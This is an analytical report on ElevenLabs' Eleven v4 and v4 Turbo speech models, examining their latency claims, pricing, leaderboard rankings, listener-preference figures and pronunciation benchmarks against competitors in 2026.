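The 95th percentile is the delay that only one request in twenty exceeds. v3 Conversational was 135 milliseconds slower than Flash at the median, but an automatic transcriber made fewer errors on its speech. These error rates are noisy, and Gradium's own moved between 4.8% and 6.2% within five days. So ElevenLabs already had an expressive model fast enough for many calls, and v4 Turbo had to match Flash's speed.

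### Two figures for Turbo

ElevenLabs gives two median latencies for v4 Turbo. Inference latency is about 100 milliseconds, excluding delays from the network and the customer's own software. Time to first speech, measured until the listener hears something, is about 150 milliseconds.

ElevenLabs' documentation now lists about 100 milliseconds for Flash as well, and about 165 for v3 Conversational. By these numbers, Turbo is as fast as Flash. This is surprising because in April ElevenLabs had described the trade-off between v3's quality and Flash's speed as "not a technical limitation that will eventually go away". If Turbo sounds at least as good as v3, ElevenLabs eliminated that trade-off within six months.

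ElevenLabs used to list Flash's latency as 75 milliseconds. It has probably changed how it measures latency, so Turbo's 100 milliseconds doesn't mean Turbo is slower than Flash.

The 50 milliseconds between Turbo's two figures have to cover the network and any silence at the start of the clip. ElevenLabs puts a typical round trip over the public internet at 20 to 200 milliseconds, so the 150-millisecond figure probably assumes a nearby server and very little silence. Customers far from a server will wait longer. ElevenLabs' *Latency optimization* gives Flash's expected time to first data as 100 to 150 milliseconds in Europe and North America, but 150 to 200 in South Asia.

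Coval measured latencies for the older models that were higher than ElevenLabs' current inference figures, by 85 milliseconds for Flash and 155 milliseconds for v3 Conversational. If an outside test found a similar gap for Turbo, its latency would be 185 to 255 milliseconds, still lower than v3 Conversational's.

In their launch post, Staniszewski and Dabkowski show a chart in which Turbo is the fastest model and the others take 262 to 814 milliseconds. But in Coval's September results, seven models from other companies had medians below 262 milliseconds, three of them below 150. Either the chart leaves out the fastest competitors or ElevenLabs measured them under less favourable conditions. Some of these models may be much less expressive than Turbo, but the chart compares only speed.

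### Why silence and averages matter

A model can send audio quickly but still keep the listener waiting if the audio begins with silence. In an example from Artificial Analysis, a clip arrives after 100 milliseconds and opens with 250 milliseconds of silence. Its Time to First Audio is 350 milliseconds, although measuring only until the first data arrives would give 100 milliseconds.

Counting the silence at the start of the audio can change a model's ranking. Coval and Gradium's *How a benchmark change produced a faster TTS model* (2026) reports that when Coval began to count it on 3 June, the measured delay of Gradium's model rose overnight from 171.9 to 429.6 milliseconds, with no change to the model. Gradium then trained a new model that starts with audible sound, and the median delay fell to 214 milliseconds. Across all the models Coval tests, silence made up 28% of the delay. Gradium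 has an interest in publicising a measure on which it does well, but that measure is also the one that matters to a caller.

Coval and Artificial Analysis both stop timing at the first 10 milliseconds of audio above a fixed loudness, so an audible breath counts as the start of speech. Coval counts breaths deliberately because people hear a breath as the beginning of a reply. An expressive model that breathes in before it speaks can therefore get a better time than one that starts with silence, even if both say their first word at the same moment.

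The choice between median and average matters too. ElevenLabs reports medians for Turbo, while the headline figure from Artificial Analysis is an average over seven days. Artificial Analysis scores 12 requests per model each day, or 84 a week. Suppose that 80 of them take 150 milliseconds and four take two seconds because a server was busy. The median is still 150 milliseconds, but the average is

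(80 × 150 + 4 × 2,000) / 84 ≈ 238 milliseconds.

Both figures are correct. The median describes a typical reply, while the average also reflects occasional slow ones, though it doesn't show whether many replies were a little slow or a few were very slow. ElevenLabs advises developers in its guide to report the median with the 95th percentile, because rare long delays make an agent feel unreliable. Its two headline figures for Turbo don't include a 95th percentile.

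### The rest of the wait

Staniszewski and Dabkowski write that Turbo can respond "faster than the average pause between two people talking". That pause is about 208 milliseconds, according to a 2009 study of ten languages by Stivers and colleagues, which Gradium cites. But the comparison covers only the speech model. Before the speech model can start, the agent has to detect that the caller has finished, transcribe the words and generate a reply.

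ElevenLabs' guide contains an illustrative budget for the whole exchange:

| Stage | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing the audio and detecting the end of the turn | 120 ms | 280 ms |
| Finishing the transcript | 60 ms | 150 ms |
| Network | 60 ms | 160 ms |
| Language model's first token | 250 ms | 600 ms |
| First audio from the speech model | 110 ms | 220 ms |
| Buffering before playback | 80 ms | 150 ms |
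| Total | 680 ms | 1,560 ms |

The typical total is more than three times the human pause, and the speech model accounts for only 16% of it. (The slow total is too pessimistic, because it assumes that every stage has a bad moment at once.)

The caller waits about 720 milliseconds with Turbo's 150 milliseconds in place of the 110, about 890 with v3 Conversational's 320, and about 1,330 with the 758 that Vapi measured for v3. These sums combine measurements from different testers and may count some network time twice, but they show that replacing v3 with any fast model saves around half a second, while replacing v3 Conversational with Turbo saves perhaps 170 milliseconds.

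A poorly chosen setting elsewhere can easily cancel that saving. If an agent waits for 700 milliseconds of silence before treating the caller's turn as over, every reply comes at least 700 milliseconds late. If the wait is much shorter, the agent will interrupt people who pause to think.

### Eleven Realtime

On 20 October 2026 ElevenLabs announced Eleven Realtime, which combines all these stages in one product. Customers choose between v1 Mini, for ordinary conversation, and v1 Max, for complex tasks, and ElevenLabs selects and tunes the components. The design is cascaded: separate components transcribe the caller, write the answer and speak it (Kim, 2026, *Introducing Eleven Realtime*). Some competitors instead use a single model that takes in and produces audio directly. A cascade leaves a written record at every step, so a developer can tell whether the agent misheard a caller or made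 a bad decision.

When Artificial Analysis asked the two versions reasoning questions aloud, Max started speaking after 0.57 seconds on average and Mini after 0.62. This is surprising because Max, unlike Mini, reasons before it answers, and ElevenLabs' release notes call Mini the fastest. Kim doesn't explain the result, but Max may open with a short filler phrase while it is still working, or run on faster hardware. Max also answered 98.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 75.9% for Mini.

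ElevenLabs doesn't name the speech model inside Realtime, but it is probably v4 Turbo. According to the company's changelog, Realtime agents have a slider for clone strength, and that setting exists only for v4 models. In its documentation, ElevenLabs also refers Realtime customers to v4's list of languages. If Turbo does provide the voice and needs its advertised 150 milliseconds, it accounts for about a quarter of the wait, leaving 420 to 470 milliseconds for recognizing speech and working out a reply.

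### What Turbo gives up

ElevenLabs promises the "highest quality audio" for v4 and "high quality audio" for Turbo, but doesn't quantify the difference in its documentation. It recommends v4 or Multilingual v2 for content such as audiobooks and video narration, and Turbo for the most expressive live agents.

The full v4 model can apparently also speak during a call. Since November, ElevenLabs' agents have switched first to Turbo, then to v4 and finally to Flash when v3 Conversational fails. Its place behind Turbo suggests v4 is slower, but ElevenLabs lists no latency for it.

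Turbo also has a stricter connection limit than Flash for developers who connect to it directly. With Flash, a connection counts towards the customer's limit only while the model is generating audio. The Business plan allows 30 such generations at once, enough for about 600 simultaneous conversations by ElevenLabs' rule of thumb. With Turbo, a connection counts for as long as it is open, and the same plan allows 105.

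A developer could close the connection whenever the caller is talking, but Gradium says opening a new one takes roughly 50 to 200 milliseconds. That delay could cancel out all the time saved by choosing a fast model.

### What v4 and Turbo cost

In August 2026, v3 cost $100 per million characters. For the first two weeks after launch, ElevenLabs charged $22 for v4 and $11 for Turbo. By 19 November, ElevenLabs' *Text to Speech API* listed about $0.08 per minute of speech for v4 and about $0.04 for Turbo.

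To compare these with prices per character, one has to assume a speaking rate. Artificial Analysis uses 825 characters a minute, so a million characters last about 1,212 minutes:

| Model | Launch price per million characters | Regular price per minute | Regular price per million characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven v3 | – | – | $100 |
| Eleven v4 | $22 | $0.08 | about $97 |
| Eleven v4 Turbo | $11 | $0.04 | about $48 |

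The $3 difference between v3 and v4 is probably rounding. At 825 characters a minute, $100 per million characters comes to 8.25 cents a minute, which ElevenLabs would also list as about $0.08. But the company assumes 1,000 characters a minute elsewhere in its documentation. If it used that rate for its prices, v4 costs about $80 per million characters and Turbo about $40. A customer with a large project should check the price per character before ordering.

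At 825 characters a minute, both models became more than four times as expensive when the launch offer ended, so the launch prices were a poor guide to the long-term cost. v4 again costs far more than the $10 Speechify charged for Simba 3.2 in August, and even Turbo costs four to five times that amount.

For a phone agent, the cost per call is still small. If a call lasts five minutes and the agent speaks for half of it, the speech costs about 10 cents with Turbo and 20 cents with v4. At 10,000 calls a day, though, the difference is about $1,000 daily. Flash costs half as much per character as ElevenLabs' standard models, so a company that moves from Flash to Turbo should pay about the same.

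For recorded work, the cost depends as much on the number of takes as on the list price. A director who needs three takes of every line pays about 24 cents per finished minute with v4. The list price of v3 is practically the same, so if v4 follows directions well enough to need two takes where v3 needs three, each finished minute costs about a third less.

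## September to December 2026: how Eleven v4's output was rated

When ElevenLabs launched v4, Staniszewski and Dabkowski wrote that Artificial Analysis ranked the model first and that about 75% of listeners preferred it to competing models in blind tests. The ranking is better evidence than the listener figure because Artificial Analysis runs the comparison itself and says it takes no money from developers for listing their models or for favourable results. But its two arenas can have different leaders, and a model can lose first place within weeks.

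### First place on which board?

In the body of their post, Staniszewski and Dabkowski give v4's rank but not the arena, date or score. Artificial Analysis calculates ratings separately for its two arenas. It also has separate leaderboards for accents, languages and prompt categories such as entertainment, each based only on the relevant votes.

On the day v4 came out, a model from Alibaba was leading one of the arenas. *全球权威AI评测平台：阿里语音合成大模型能力得分全球第一*, published on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 on 28 September, reported that Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS had taken first place in the Controlled Voice Arena with a score of 1,177. All models in that arena speak with the same cloned voices. The one-sentence report, credited to Shanghai Securities News, gives no confidence interval and no score for the runner-up.

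Both companies could be right. The simplest explanation is that v4 led the Provider Voice Arena, where it uses ElevenLabs' stock voices. ElevenLabs should do relatively well there because it has thousands of voices to choose from and considers the choice of voice more important than the choice of model. It loses that advantage in the Controlled Voice Arena.

The dates may also differ. ElevenLabs last updated its launch post on 19 October, so v4 could have overtaken Alibaba's model in the three weeks after the bulletin. Or v4 may have led only one category, though ElevenLabs would then probably have named it. A category lead would also be less certain. If the votes divide evenly among the four categories, each has a quarter of them, and a new model's interval about doubles, from ±16 points to ±32.

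### The score v4 had to beat

If the claim refers to the Provider Voice Arena, it's possible to estimate how far v4 had to improve on v3. Gradium (2026) copied part of that board on 8 September, less than three weeks before the launch:

| Place | Model | Rating | Leader's expected win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 1,282 | – |
| 2 | Inworld Realtime TTS-2 | 1,252 | 54% |
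| 3 | Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus | 1,241 | 56% |
| 8 | Eleven v3 Conversational | 1,210 | 60% |
| 9 | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | 1,208 | 60% |
| 14 | Eleven v3 | 1,175 | 65% |
| 18 | Gradium TTS | 1,149 | 68% |

Eleven v4 needed a rating of about 1,282 points, 107 more than v3's, to take first place from Sonic 3.6. At that rating, listeners would prefer v4 to v3 about 65% of the time, or roughly 62% to 68% given errors of ±12 points on v3's rating and ±16 on v4's. In August, v3 led Multilingual v2 by 76 points, so v4 would be a bigger step up than v3 was.

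This estimate may be too high, because Sonic 3.6 was only twelve days old when Gradium checked the leaderboard, and its rating may have fallen before v4 arrived. But Google released Gemini 3.8 TTS the week before v4, and if that model entered the arena near the top, v4 may have needed more than 1,282 to lead. If v4 led the other arena instead, the estimate doesn't apply, because scores there are on a different scale.

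First place can also be close to a tie. When Simba 3.2 led the arena in August, it was two points ahead of Alibaba's model, with an interval of ±16 on each score. If the errors are independent, a lead has to be about 23 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Artificial Analysis listed plausible ranks of first to second for Simba and first to third for Alibaba's model, but companies that advertise "#1" usually leave out such ranges.

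The arena's top model also changes often. Inworld's Realtime TTS 1.5 Max led in May with 1,208 points, Simba in early August with 1,229 and Sonic 3.6 in early September with 1,282. By then, 1,208 points was only enough for ninth place. Artificial Analysis recalculates the ratings several times a day and enters new models in more comparisons, so a strong newcomer can reach the top quickly. A first-place ranking from September or October is therefore weak evidence of v4's rank in December.

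Eleven v3 has probably slipped further since Gradium's reading, simply because more models have come out.

### Eleven v4 Turbo

Only v4 holds first place. Staniszewski and Dabkowski say Turbo uses "that same technology", but they don't claim that Turbo also ranks first.

Eleven v3 Conversational, the real-time version of v3, is faster than v3 and costs half as much, but it was 35 points ahead of v3 in Gradium's reading of 8 September. It had about 1,220 points on 21 August, according to Artificial Analysis' *v3 Conversational Quality Elo, Speed & Price Analysis*. Turbo may therefore not score lower than v4, even though ElevenLabs promises higher audio quality for v4.

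This may be because two of the arena's four prompt categories are customer service and assistants, the uses a conversational model is made for. Those categories could also favor Turbo. A customer who only wants pleasant speech should listen to both models before paying double for v4.

### What a 75% preference rate implies

Staniszewski and Dabkowski's other claim comes with a chart in which v4 wins between 65% and 81% of comparisons, depending on the rival. On the Elo scale, these are very large leads. The last column of this table names the models that a leader with 1,282 points would beat that often, going by the August ratings:

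| v4's win rate | Elo gap | Models about that far below 1,282 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 108 | Eleven v3 (1,173) |
| 75% | 191 | Multilingual v2 (1,097), Chatterbox HD (1,085) |
| 81% | 252 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (1,032), MAI-Voice-1 (1,028) |

If v4 was about as good as the September leader and the company's tests worked like the arena, then the strongest model v4 was tested against was about as good as v3, and the typical one was about as good as Multilingual v2, which dates from 2023.

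Suppose instead that ElevenLabs tested v4 against the best models available. To beat Sonic 3.6 in 65% of comparisons, v4 would need about 1,390 points, which would put it 108 points ahead of any other model on the board. By comparison, the second and third models were 11 points apart, and the top ten in August were all within 56 points of each other. Such a lead isn't impossible, because a developer can improve that much within a few versions. Cartesia's Sonic 3 had 1,071 points in August, 211 fewer than Sonic 3.6 had a month later. But Cartesia made that gain in two steps, with Sonic 3.5 in between, and Sonic 3.6 led the next model by only 30 points.

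There are several less dramatic explanations for the 75%.

A model's preference rate depends heavily on its opponents. OfflineTTS's *TTS Arena Leaderboard 2026* (2026) lists the share of its arena votes that each model had won by May. The leader had won 73.3% and v3 68.9%. Their ratings were about 30 points apart, so the leader would have beaten v3 only about 54% of the time. Both had high shares because most of the 74 models on the board were much weaker. A rate of 75% against a mixed field is therefore about what one would expect from any top model, and v3 was only six percentage points short of it.

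**The scripts.** ElevenLabs named the chart's image file "Expressiveness-chart", which suggests that the listeners judged expressiveness or heard emotional lines. Suppose that v4 wins 80% of comparisons on emotional lines and 55% on neutral ones. If four fifths of the scripts are emotional, it wins

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 55% = 75%.

If only a quarter of the material is emotional, which may be closer to the arena's mix, Eleven v4 wins about 61% of comparisons, and the Elo gap shrinks from 191 points to about 80. It's fair to test an expressive model on expressive material, and the 75% figure is more relevant to a game studio, but a bank that wants its opening hours read aloud can expect a win rate closer to 55%.

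A comparison's result also depends on whether the tester uses the first take or picks the best of several. Suppose two models are equally good and their takes vary in quality. If the tester keeps the best of three takes from model A but generates only one from model B, A will win 75% of the time, because the best of the four takes is equally likely to be any of them and three are A's.

That is an extreme case, because it assumes that listeners always recognise the better take and that the models are otherwise identical. Nothing suggests that ElevenLabs did this, but the example shows how much a little selection could matter, especially since ElevenLabs advises its users to generate several versions. The arenas use each model's first attempt.

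**Listeners or votes.** Staniszewski and Dabkowski write that about 75% "of listeners" preferred v4, while the chart gives the share of comparisons it won. These can differ a lot. If each person judges nine pairs and counts as preferring v4 when they choose it at least five times, v4 needs to win only about 61% of the votes for 75% of people to prefer it. The two figures in the post match well enough that both probably refer to votes, so this possibility is the least likely of the four.

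The number of votes probably matters less. With 200 votes per rival, a 75% win rate would have a margin of error of about plus or minus six percentage points, so v4 would still win clearly. The difference between 65% and 81% would also be too large to explain by chance, so at least one rival, preferred by about a third of listeners, came considerably closer to v4 than the others did.

The 75% seems more likely to come from weaker rivals and emotional scripts together than from a lead of more than 100 points over every other model. Eleven v4 could still be the best model on the market, but by a margin closer to those between previous leaders.

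Staniszewski and Dabkowski describe the opponents as "competing models", which normally means models from other companies, so v3 probably wasn't among them. When ElevenLabs released the final v3, Reeve compared it with the old version rather than with competitors. Neither the 72% nor the 75% therefore measures how often people prefer v4 to v3, and the two figures aren't directly comparable. The arena estimate of about 65% does compare v4 with v3, though indirectly.

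### Pronunciation

Listeners can prefer a model for its expression even if it misreads postcodes. Staniszewski and Dabkowski say that Turbo can accurately pronounce medical terms, but a hospital would want stronger evidence of that than a preference vote.

Besides shorthand and email addresses, the Artificial Analysis pronunciation test includes names like Arkansas and words whose pronunciation depends on their meaning, such as "wound", which can be an injury or the past tense of "wind". Artificial Analysis sends the text as written and leaves any normalisation setting at its default, so a model may do worse than it could if its maker turns normalisation off by default to save time.

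The closest thing to a baseline for v4 Turbo is an August test of v3 Conversational. Gradium (2026) had native speakers judge 500 difficult sentences in five languages. Of these, 350 tested one kind of item each, such as dates, acronyms or email addresses, and the other 150 combined several kinds in an insurance claim, an IT ticket or an order. A sentence passed only if the listener heard every element correctly and completely.

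| Model | Sentences passed | Place in the Provider Voice Arena, 8 September |
|---|---|---|
| Gradium TTS | 81.0% | 18 |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 75.1% | 1 |
| Eleven v3 Conversational | 65.4% | 8 |
| Inworld Realtime TTS-2 | 61.5% | 2 |

Gradium designed this test and came first in it, so its own score deserves some suspicion. It has less reason to favour one competitor over another, and the other three models still rank in a different order than in the arena. Realtime TTS-2 ranked second with listeners but passed no more sentences than v3 Conversational, as the gap of 3.9 percentage points between them is within the margin of error. So v4's first place, on whichever board, is weak evidence that it reads account numbers correctly.

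ElevenLabs' own results for v3 looked far better. In February, Reeve reported an error rate of 4.9% on the company's internal benchmark of numbers and symbols, while v3 Conversational failed 34.6% of Gradium's sentences in August. v3 Conversational is a different model and may well be worse at this, but much of the difference probably comes from the tests, since each company wrote its own sentences and did well on them.

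The scoring rules also differ, since Artificial Analysis counts each difficult item separately, while Gradium fails a whole sentence for one mistake. A model that reads 87% of items correctly would pass about 66% of sentences with three such items, assuming its errors are independent (0.87³ ≈ 0.66). So if v4 scored 87% at Artificial Analysis, that would not necessarily be an improvement on v3 Conversational's 65.4% from Gradium.

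### Few outside reviews

Independent assessments of v4's sound seem to be scarce. By early December, there was little praise or complaint from named professionals, and detailed reviews were hard to find from the audiobook narrators, game developers and dubbing directors for whom ElevenLabs says it built the model.

The press mostly repeated the specifications. Webrazzi, for example, summarised the launch by the number of languages, the ten-second cloning and Turbo's low latency, but readers can't judge from these how v4 sounds. The arenas cover only ten of the 91 languages ElevenLabs lists, so it would be useful to have an informal test of v4 in a few smaller languages, similar to the one The Decoder ran in German on the v3 alpha.

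Developers have been more concerned with whether v4 works in their systems. The jambonz guide, for instance, covers rejected voices and ignored settings but not the quality of the acting. On Vapi's Humanness Index, v3 was in joint first place on 15 October, more than two weeks after v4's release. Vapi had probably not yet added v4, since test sites often take a while to add new models, but its listeners may instead not have found v4 more human than v3.

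Two smaller projects publicly compare speech models. tts-bench ranks 99 models that people can run on their own computers and has a separate leaderboard for 26 paid services, including ElevenLabs. It publishes clips of the services reading the same prompts, along with their speed, prices and automatic scores. Hugging Face's *Open TTS Leaderboard* (2026) appeared two days after v4 but concentrates on open-source models rather than commercial ones like v4.

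Automatic scores like tts-bench's would probably underrate an expressive model. The site scores its local models on predicted naturalness, how accurately software can transcribe the speech, and how closely a clone matches the original voice. A convincing whisper or scream could lose points on the last two. tts-bench treats human votes as the "ground truth" and the automatic scores as a backstop.

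The entertainment category of the Artificial Analysis arenas is probably the most relevant quick public check of v4's acting, as long as v4's lead there is larger than the margin of error.
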